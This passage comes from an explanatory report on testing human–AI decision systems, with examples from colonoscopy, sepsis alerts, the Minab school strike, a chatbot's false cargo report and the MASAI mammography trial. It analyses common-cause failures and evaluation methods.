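If the loss of skill is real, doctors who have used the software are no longer a neutral standard for testing it, even when they work without it. In the later period, 25.3% with the software looks better than 22.4% without it, but no better than the rate before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had already changed how they worked.

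A later trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
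|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the software was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the software was removed was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval includes a modest decline but excludes one as large as the one in the Polish study. However, the two studies used different software and measures of detection, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed few procedures in the last phase.

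The studies also tested different conditions, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without software did not decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal, though over three years doctors may improve for unrelated reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. In a published reply to critics, three of that study's researchers say they designed it to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

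### Better evidence and what it costs

The most direct way to learn what would have happened without an action is to skip it in some cases. A hospital could withhold the extra treatment from a random sample of flagged patients and record how many deteriorate. It would need about 92 such patients to estimate a 40% risk to within about 10 percentage points. In the ward example, about 18 of them would deteriorate because they didn't get the treatment. Nobody could justify that for a treatment known to work, but withholding it is easier to defend if the hospital doesn't yet know whether acting on alerts helps. Running the model before launch without showing staff its alerts avoids the problem, but those data will become outdated as patients and treatments change.

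Randomising access to the model tests the broader question of whether using it improves outcomes, regardless of how its measured accuracy changes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which groups of caregivers get the model. Researchers then compare average outcomes between the groups with and without it. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other changes during the same months can distort the result, as may have happened in Poland. A trial needs many wards and enough time, and its result applies to the version tested. If developers retrain the model every few months, the evidence may be out of date before the trial ends.

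Causal modelling tries to estimate the missing outcomes from existing data. The model predicts what would happen to a patient with and without treatment, rather than whether the patient will deteriorate. If earlier trials show that treatment halves the risk, a recorded rate of 20% among treated patients implies a rate of 40% without treatment. This correction depends on the assumed effect, so if treatment really cuts the risk by a quarter, the untreated rate is about 27%. Estimating the effect from hospital records rather than trials requires similar patients who did and didn't get the treatment, and a record of why doctors chose it. A nurse's unrecorded worry can bias the estimate, just as the loan officer's interviews did.

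Audits of rejected cases address selective labels. The benefits office could investigate a random 500 of the 9,000 claims its model passed over. If it found fraud in 15 of them, or 3%, it would estimate 270 frauds among all 9,000 and a sensitivity of 53%. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 43% to 69%, and the audit would subject 485 honest people to an investigation. To run a similar audit, a bank would have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses. Courts have much less freedom to experiment. D'Amour describes how Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate systems using decisions people have already made, and says they applied their methods to a real criminal justice case.

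People's skills need separate measurement too. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the task. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They propose regular practice with the software off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Patients treated without the software may miss some benefit, so a hospital could do part of this practice in simulation.

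All of these methods depend on records of whether anyone saw the alert, what they did and when. Keeping these records takes staff time, but without them an analyst can't tell an alert that prevented harm from a false alarm.

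## How one failed check passes through the whole cycle

An error that reaches a patient or a claimant has usually passed several checks. A hospital that tests each check separately may find that each catches most errors. It can conclude from this that almost no errors could get past all the checks only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons.

### Two checks that each catch 80% of errors

Suppose a model recommends drugs for 1,000 patients, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. A doctor reviews every recommendation, and a pharmacist then reviews every one the doctor accepts. The hospital has tested both of them on a mixed set of errors, and each missed 20%. If their misses are independent, the doctor misses 10 of the 50 errors and the pharmacist misses 2 of those 10:

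50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2

On these figures, two patients get the wrong drug, and the two checks together stop 96% of the errors.

Now suppose that the model made 10 of the 50 errors because the patient's allergy list left out an allergy. The doctor and the pharmacist consult the same list, so each misses 90% of these errors and catches the rest only by happening to know about the allergy. Each misses only 2.5% of the other 40 errors.

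| Source of the error | Errors | Missed by the doctor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared allergy list | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Anything else | 40 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Total | 50 | 10 | about 8 |

The doctor still misses 10 of the 50 errors, or 20%, and the pharmacist would too if she reviewed all 50. Their separate test results are unchanged, but about eight patients now get the wrong drug instead of two. The pharmacist misses 81% of the errors that get past the doctor because almost all of them come from the list they both rely on.

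This is a common-cause failure, because the faulty list defeats both checks. In general,

share of errors that pass both checks = m₁ × m₂ + C

where m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the two checks, and C is the covariance, which measures how far they tend to miss the same errors. With independent misses C is zero. In the allergy example it is 0.1225, so the share is 0.04 + 0.1225, or about 16% of the 50 errors. Two miss rates of 20% are compatible with any result from no wrong drugs, if the doctor and pharmacist never miss the same error, to ten, if they always do. To find out which, the hospital has to give both of them the same errors and count how many get past both.

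The usual remedies for a weak check do little about a shared fault.

| Change to the allergy example | Patients who get the wrong drug |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 |
| The doctor and pharmacist catch every error that doesn't come from the list | 8.1 |
| A third reviewer, as good as the other two, checks the same list | 7.3 |
| A nurse asks each patient about allergies and other drugs, and misses half of all remaining errors | 4.1 |
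| Staff correct half of the faulty entries before the model uses them | 4.1 |

The nurse prevents more harm than another pharmacist would because her information comes from the patient. Tested alone, she would look like the worst reviewer, since she misses 50% of errors and the others miss 20%.

Checks can also depend on each other without sharing a source. Suppose the original misses were independent, but the pharmacist looks less carefully when she sees the doctor's signature and misses half of the errors instead of a fifth. Five wrong drugs then get through instead of two. Testing her on unsigned orders would not reveal this. The hospital could hide the signature until she has finished, but that would not correct a faulty allergy list.

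### The person and the machine as two loops

To find a shared fault before it does harm, someone has to work out where each check gets its information. A diagram with one shared cycle doesn't show this. Blaha (2018), in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, instead gave the machine its own observe–orient–decide–act loop.

The machine's loop is the same as Boyd's except in orientation, where chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, the operating system replaces cultural traditions, and the machine's algorithms and stored knowledge replace previous experience. The machine's action often changes only what appears on a display, but that display may be what the person observes next.

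Blaha describes two ways to connect the loops. With concurrent loops, the person and the machine work in parallel and exchange messages. Each message is one of several things the recipient observes, and it may arrive late. For example, a nurse may examine a patient and also receive a sepsis alert. With integrated loops, the action of one becomes the input to the other. Blaha considers integrated loops essential where people experience the world only through a machine, as when they manage satellites or defend computer networks.

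Blaha treats the person's orientation and decision as independent of the machine's, even when their loops are integrated. The person may reason independently, but from evidence that is not independent of the machine. Blaha recommends showing people the machine's decisions as well as its actions, and building models of the user into the machine so that it can adapt to the user's needs. Both could make a machine easier to work with, but neither gives the person a second source of evidence. The paper is conceptual and does not claim that one design is best.

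LaMonica and colleagues (2022) turned the idea of paired loops into diagrams called OODA², in which the two loops may run at very different speeds. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) built on these diagrams in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They thought the earlier work lacked a defined engineering process and a systematic list of ways an interaction can fail.

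### Tracing a failure through both loops

Larwood and colleagues want engineers to look for such failures while they are still designing a system, when changes are cheaper. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw an activity diagram with a separate lane for each person or system, showing what each does and in what order.
2. Mark every point where the person and the machine interact.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each interaction.
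4. Restate those failures in terms of the particular application.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects on the whole system.

For the third step, they offer two sets of questions. One set concerns the machine's behaviour. The hospital examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Property | What the analyst asks | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output, overall and for each group of cases? | A sepsis model works for most patients but not for pregnant ones |
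| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a persistent pattern? | Scores are too low whenever laboratory results are old |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | Two summaries of the same notes list different allergies |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? | One extra heartbeat a minute switches an alert on |
| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for doubtful inputs and report how sure it is? | A score gives a loose sensor the same weight as a reliable one |
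| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design? | A model for adults gives absurd scores for young teenagers |

The other set concerns human intent. The analyst asks whether the person means to use the output as the designer intended, and classifies the answer as use, misuse, abuse or disuse. A model can pass every behavioural test and still contribute to an accident if people rely on it for something it wasn't designed to do.

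Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary air traffic control system. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it earlier. In their example, software recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. The controller also works out a plan, then chooses between the two.

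When the recommended sequence reaches the controller, it might keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. If it makes no sense, the controller loses time just when the software was supposed to save it. If this happens often, the controller may start to ignore the software, which is disuse, or accept a sequence without understanding it, which is misuse. The failure has two possible causes earlier in the cycle: data near the limits of what the system was designed for, and a sequence that changes in response to tiny changes in the input.

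Different parts of the failure need different remedies. Engineers could widen the range of conditions the software can handle, or have it warn the controller when conditions are near the limits of that range, although those limits can be difficult to detect. Training could help controllers judge when to trust the software, and supervisors could look for unusual patterns in how often controllers accept its recommendations.

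One failure can also grow or shrink as it passes through the system. Suppose an alert switches on above a score of 50 and off below it. A patient whose score moves between 49 and 51 would set it off repeatedly. Keeping the alert on until the score falls below 45, a technique called hysteresis, stops these small movements from disturbing the staff who receive the alerts. A second unstable program placed after the score could make the disturbance worse.

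Nobody has yet shown that the method works better than existing ones. The paper illustrates it with one invented case and does not compare the failures that analysts find with and without it. The paper also concentrates on the second, third and fourth steps, and offers no fixed procedure for the fifth because each system differs. This gap is serious for common-cause failures, because an analyst who examines interactions one at a time could approve the doctor's use of the allergy list and then the pharmacist's without noticing that both use the same list. To reveal this, the diagram would have to show where each check gets its information, as well as the exchanges between people and machines.

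### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that two US Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a radio interview about reporting by Drop Site News, gives a toll of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers.

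The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial internal military investigation found that US forces were likely responsible. WBOI says that the US broadcaster NPR has confirmed a preliminary Pentagon finding of US responsibility. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

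Public evidence also shows that the building's use had changed. The school stood on land once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances separating it from the base, apparently complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows the walls brightly painted, with a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

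What happened inside the US military is much less certain. The Pentagon has not released its report on the strike, so the fullest account comes from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times. They said they could share only limited information.

| Stage | What the reporting describes | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed officials; satellite images support the change of use |
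| Observe | In 2019 an analyst logged changes to the site in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database | A Bloomberg report from June 2026 |
| Orient | Some staff expected targeting software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence | Unnamed officials |
| Decide | Work on the target list that used to take hours took minutes, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site | Unnamed officials |
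| Act | US forces hit the school among more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | The preliminary finding, for US responsibility |
| Feedback | Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible | Unnamed officials |

In 2019, an analyst reportedly looked at the target again and recorded what had changed. Stale data often go unnoticed because nobody has looked again, but here the note was in a separate system, so a later reviewer who checked the target against the main database would have found only the old classification.

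That classification then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs to help the military choose and plan strikes. The site became a recommended target for the first day. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all had a part in the steps that follow. But according to the officials, Maven now sits between the original intelligence and the later reviews. A lawyer who saw the site described only as a Revolutionary Guard facility could have applied the law correctly and still approved the strike. The published accounts do not establish what each reviewer saw, so nobody outside the investigation can say how many checks the outdated entry passed through.

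Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, seem to have counted on a check that did not exist. They expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, and the officials did not know why they expected this. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract says.

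If both accounts are right, the software may have worked as specified while the larger system had a gap. In Larwood and colleagues' terms, relying on Maven to find stale intelligence would be misuse, even though the staff acted in good faith. It would also be worse than relying on a check that misses 20% of errors, because an imagined check stops none and may lead people to drop a real one.

The military had also cut back a check that might have used different evidence. Specialists in civilian harm map the civilian surroundings of a target and assess who is likely to be there. According to people with direct knowledge of the cuts, the Pentagon reduced several of these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Officials said that commanders had also decided not to involve the specialists in planning. Their review had become routine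 but was not compulsory. Nobody knows whether their review would have saved the school, as the Los Angeles Times account notes. If they had worked from the same database entry, they might have missed the error too.

The order for an overwhelming first attack left less time for all of this. Reviewers short of time are more likely to skip looking for evidence outside the database, such as recent images.

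### Whether AI or people caused the strike

Within weeks of the strike, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that commentators were wrong to blame AI. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told him that the compound was probably on a list of targets that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. By this account, human analysts missed public information about the school or failed to record it, and reviewers did not notice the new walls.

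Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search could have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. People normally reviewed targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and sent anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. Military experts did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison for Minab.

The evidence supports the first half of this argument better than the second. No published account describes a model inventing the military classification, and the faulty entry was years old. But a program can find a school in business listings only if someone gives it access to them and has it search them. The military already had software that combined many sources, and by the officials' account it did not flag the problem. In the practice Albergotti describes, the computer comparison also came only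 after a person had noticed an anomaly, so it would not have happened if the reviewer had noticed nothing.

The software may have contributed even if people made the original error. The officials interviewed by the Los Angeles Times blamed a combination of factors, including outdated intelligence, haste, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. If staff looked less carefully because they trusted Maven to find inconsistencies, the software affected the outcome without producing a wrong output. The investigation's full report might show how much each factor mattered, since investigators could compare what people saw with what they did.

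That report remains unpublished. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary intended to withhold it until after the US midterm elections at the earliest. Officials had described the investigation as all but complete for months, but the Pentagon said it was still going on and there was nothing to announce. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed. This Russian news item, which relays The Atlantic, is a weak source, but it is consistent with the earlier reports of delay.

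The delay affects the next round of decisions as well as public accountability. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military also put off a related intelligence review. If other entries in the database are out of date for the same reason, they remain available to the next planners for as long as such a review is delayed.

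### The false report on a ship's cargo

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an incorrect intelligence report. CNN first reported this on 18 September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN's unnamed sources and did not independently confirm it. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

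The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Such plausible but false output is often called a hallucination. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.

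Commanders received a document that, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, was formatted like any other. They treated it as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that all four of CNN's sources said the military moved to intercept it. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

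Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the boarding. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war", though boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to fighting.

An error in the machine's orientation became the analyst's observation, and the analyst's report became the commanders' observation. The mistaken information looked more reliable at each handover. Readers may doubt a chatbot's answer, but a standard report suggests that a trained analyst has weighed the evidence. The second use of AI changed the report's layout and, as far as anyone has reported, included no checks of its content.

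CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has said which checks the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. It is also unclear why officials looked again. The system had a last check that worked if procedure required a review before boarding, but the military was just lucky if one officer happened to be suspicious.

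Sources told CNN that similar errors had happened before, but gave no number. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Even rare errors could add up. The Defense Department says that more than 1.3 million people used its GenAI.mil service within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a false report that circulated, ten million would lead to ten such reports. Nobody has published the real rate or said that the analyst used this service.

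### What stopped one error and not the other

The boarding stopped because someone checked the report against the intelligence behind it. This worked because the chatbot had misinterpreted the intelligence, and whatever officials examined was enough to expose the error. If they had only reread the report, or asked the chatbot to confirm it, they might well have gone ahead.

In Minab, the main database was itself wrong, so a reviewer who traced the target to its entry would have found only that the planners had copied it correctly. To discover the school, the reviewer needed a source outside that database, such as a new image, a public listing or the analyst's note from 2019. A rule that requires staff to check the original record could therefore prevent another false cargo report without preventing another outdated target.

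The circumstances of the two operations probably mattered too. Boarding a Chinese ship was a single, unusual action with obvious political risks, so officials had a reason to look again, and they had some time to do it while aircraft and armed teams got into position. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day of a war. Planners had prepared the target list in advance, and nothing in the school's entry marked it as unusual. This explanation is inferred from the published accounts, none of which compares how long people spent reviewing each decision.

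The successful check also came very late. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the intelligence on the manifest before writing anything, when a mistake would have taken only a few minutes to fix. A label stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo, with a link to the evidence, would have given every later reader a reason and a way to check it. For Minab, a link between the 2019 note and the targeting database, or a date on the entry showing when someone had last confirmed the building's use, would have served the same purpose.

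Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how serious they were. Such a function might have saved the school if it had access to the 2019 note or to recent images, which could have exposed the old classification. With access only to the main database, it would have added little, because it would have been checking the target against the same outdated record.

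## Testing the person and the model together

Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model on past patients and finds a sensitivity of 80%. It then tests the alert screen with nurses in a training room, where they respond correctly to 95% of alerts. Multiplying the two figures suggests that 76% of patients with sepsis will get a correct response. On the ward, however, most alerts are false, and after a few weeks the nurses respond to only 60% of all alerts. If they respond equally often to true and false alerts, 48% of patients with sepsis get a response.

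Neither test was faulty, but neither could measure how false alerts would change the nurses' behaviour, because the training room had few false alerts and the test on past patients had no nurses. Improving one part of the system can even make the whole system perform worse. If developers lower the alert threshold, sensitivity might rise to 90% while the extra false alarms reduce the nurses' response rate to 50%. The ward would then respond to 45% of sepsis cases instead of 48%.

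A joint test also needs a definition of success. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways human oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection means recognising a wrong output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means relying on the system when it is right and intervening when it is wrong, up to the point of complementarity. Nurses on a ward could be good at handover, returning to the paper chart when the software crashes, but poor at noticing a wrong score while the software is running.

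### Hazard analysis of the joint system

Hazard analysis can start before anyone has built the software. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), a review that concentrates on aviation, Wang and Pinto note that safety analysts have traditionally counted the human operator only as a way to reduce a system's hazards. They argue that the analysis should also include human failures.

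Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), described in Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), analyzes people and software together by treating both as controllers. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might act that way.

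The table applies the last two steps to one action, a nurse calling the rapid response team after a sepsis alert. The examples are hypothetical.

| How the action can be unsafe | On the ward | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The nurse does not call for a patient who is getting worse | Old laboratory results keep the score low, and she takes the missing alert as reassurance |
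| Someone takes it when it causes harm | The team goes to a stable patient while another collapses | The software lists alerts by time, not by urgency |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse calls two hours after the alert | The software sent the alert to a colleague whose shift had ended |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The nurse cancels the call when the score falls | The software replaced a missing value with a normal one |

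In the third row, every part may have worked as specified. The software sent the alert to the nurse on its list, and that nurse went home on time. A test for broken components would find nothing, but the analysis leads to a requirement that the software pass an unanswered alert to someone else after ten minutes. The first row suggests that the screen should show "no current score" when the blood results are too old. The hospital can turn both requirements into test cases.

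STPA doesn't estimate how often any of this will happen. It also depends on an accurate diagram. If the analysts don't know that nurses routinely silence repeated alerts, they won't ask what happens when a nurse silences an important one. Watching a few shifts before drawing the diagram would help.

### Proofs that include a model of the person

Engineers can also apply formal methods to the whole ward, including its staff. Mathematical proof appeals to them because they cannot test every situation in the field. Wang and Pinto cite a prediction that an autonomous car would have to drive billions of miles in realistic conditions to establish its safety statistics.

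A proof about a ward needs a model of the machine, its environment and the people. Engineers can model the machine because they design it, and they can describe the environment from their knowledge of the field. Wang and Pinto consider people much harder to model, because their behaviour depends on psychological and social factors that are difficult to formalise.

Suppose the hospital wants to prove that a doctor reaches every patient within 45 minutes of an alert. In its model, a nurse notices the alert within 10 minutes, examines the patient for no more than 10 and calls a doctor, who arrives within 20. The longest possible path takes 40 minutes, so the property holds. But if a nurse in the model can miss an alert while helping someone else, the delay has no limit and the property is false. Paging a second nurse doesn't limit the delay, because she may be busy too.

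The engineers therefore have to choose between strict assumptions, which give a proof about unusually reliable nurses, and loose ones, under which they can prove very little. They could instead try to prove that a doctor arrives in time in 95% of cases, but they would need to know how the chance of missing an alert depends on workload, trust and attention. Wang and Pinto describe these states as useful in engineering but hard to define precisely or measure directly. Workload has no agreed formal definition, and different measures of it can give conflicting results. Performance can also suffer when people have too little to do, so a model in which nurses miss more alerts only as they get busier would make wrong predictions for a quiet night shift.

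The method is better at finding bad sequences of events than at showing that none exist. Suppose a doctor silences a patient's alerts for four hours, the patient moves to another ward, and the new nurse takes the lack of alerts as a good sign. This is an example of mode confusion, in which a person is mistaken about the machine's state. A program that tries every order of events could find this sequence even if no tester thought of it. It can't show how often nurses make the mistake, and it can't find sequences that depend on behaviour missing from the program's model of the system.

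### Simulation with planted errors

Testers can measure how many wrong outputs people catch by inserting known errors into a realistic exercise. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. In a hospital, testers could use the hazard analysis to choose the errors, such as a score based on yesterday's blood count or a summary that leaves out an allergy. They could then have clinicians work through simulated cases at the usual pace, with the usual interruptions.

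Testers also need to count how often the reviewer rejects a right output. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, which Wang and Pinto describe as one of the most successful quantitative theories of human performance, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to report one of them. It measures the ability as

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

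where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Here are two imaginary reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 196 of 980 (20%) | 1.68 |
| Reviewer B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 69 of 980 (7%) | 1.73 |

A catches more errors because she objects more readily, but the two reviewers are about equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If the hospital wants B to catch 16 errors, it can ask her to object more often, but she will also reject many more correct outputs. To catch more errors without those extra rejections, the hospital has to raise d′, for instance by showing both reviewers when staff took the blood sample.

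The number and frequency of planted errors both affect how well the test measures reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. But errors may be rare in real use, and the review of experiments that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people are less watchful when automation is almost always right. To plant 100 errors at a realistic rate of 2%, the testers would need 5,000 cases, or 500 hours of work at six minutes per case. Planting one error in every five cases would take only 50 hours, but would probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in real use.

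Hiding the errors in normal work would make the exercise somewhat less artificial, but someone must then make sure that no planted error reaches a patient. Neither version can measure how people handle errors that nobody thought to plant. An exercise can still test for common-cause failure if the doctor and the pharmacist receive the same planted errors.

### Running the model in silence

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live data but hides the output from staff, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's second sepsis model. The hospital does this to find faults that don't show up in tidy past data, such as results that arrive an hour late or a laboratory that uses a different label. It can also count how many alerts staff would have received per shift. Because nobody acts on the output, the model doesn't influence the outcomes.

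A silent trial can also show the most that alerts could help. Suppose that 60 patients develop sepsis in three months and the model flags 48 of them, but doctors had already ordered treatment for 36 of these 48 before the model flagged them. Alerts could therefore have brought treatment forward for at most the other 12 flagged patients. If the model also raised 900 false alerts, staff would have had to deal with 75 of them for each patient who might have benefited, and the hospital could reasonably decide not to put the model into use.

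Even if the greatest possible benefit is large enough to justify going on, the trial does not show how much of it staff would achieve. They might dismiss half of the 12 useful alerts and treat some healthy patients because of the false ones. The trial also creates an ethical problem, since the model may correctly warn of a danger that nobody at the bedside has noticed. The hospital should decide before the trial who will look at the hidden output and when that person must alert the staff.

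### First use on live cases

The next step is to show the output to a small group of users and watch closely. DECIDE-AI, a guideline by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), lists 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones that researchers should report from such early clinical studies. Researchers should describe the users as well as the patients, how the system fitted into the work, any changes to it during the study, and errors and harms. They should also report usability, how far users agreed with the system, and how their performance changed as they got used to it.

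Observers on the ward may see problems that no earlier test would show. For example, alerts may arrive during the morning round, when the nurse who should answer them is away from the screen. A doctor may also copy the model's explanation into the notes, where the next doctor takes it for a colleague's opinion. The project can fix such problems with little work while only a few wards use the system.

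DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline, so it sets no pass mark, and a study can follow it fully even if the system it describes doesn't help. Small studies also provide little evidence about rare harms. If none of 300 patients is seriously injured, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as about 1%. An eight-week study may also end before staff become complacent.

### A trial that measured missed cancers

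Outcome trials have to be large because most patients do equally well with or without the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%, for example, researchers need about 6,700 patients in each group. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the much larger Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

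In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, which is standard practice. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to consider, according to Lund University, where the trial's leader works. The trial therefore tested both the software's advice and the division of labour between people and software.

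The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. This rate is a good test of the whole process because it includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
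| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of generally more aggressive types (non-luminal A) | 43 | 59 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (rate ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had designed it to show non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. The trial met that target because the upper limit of 1.18 falls just below 1.20.

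Earlier results from the trial were more clearly favourable. Radiologists' screen-reading workload fell by 44%, and screening found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Standard practice requires 2,000 readings for 1,000 examinations. A 44% cut leaves 1,120, the total there would be if one radiologist read 880 of the examinations and two read the other 120. The headline about aggressive cancers goes further than the evidence, because Gommers and colleagues only describe the counts of each type and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

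The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if interval cancers don't fall. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Working back from the published figures, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that the next round would have caught anyway, or ones that would never have caused harm, and chance may account for part of the difference. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%. Following the women through later rounds of screening would help show how many benefited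 from earlier detection.

A comparison of totals can't show how often radiologists corrected the software, or whether sorting the examinations did more good than marking them. The design also has a possible common-cause failure. If the software gives a dangerous tumour a low score, the examination loses its second reader, and the remaining radiologist probably sees no mark on the tumour. The interval cancer rate includes any cancers missed this way, so the result is reassuring about their overall number.

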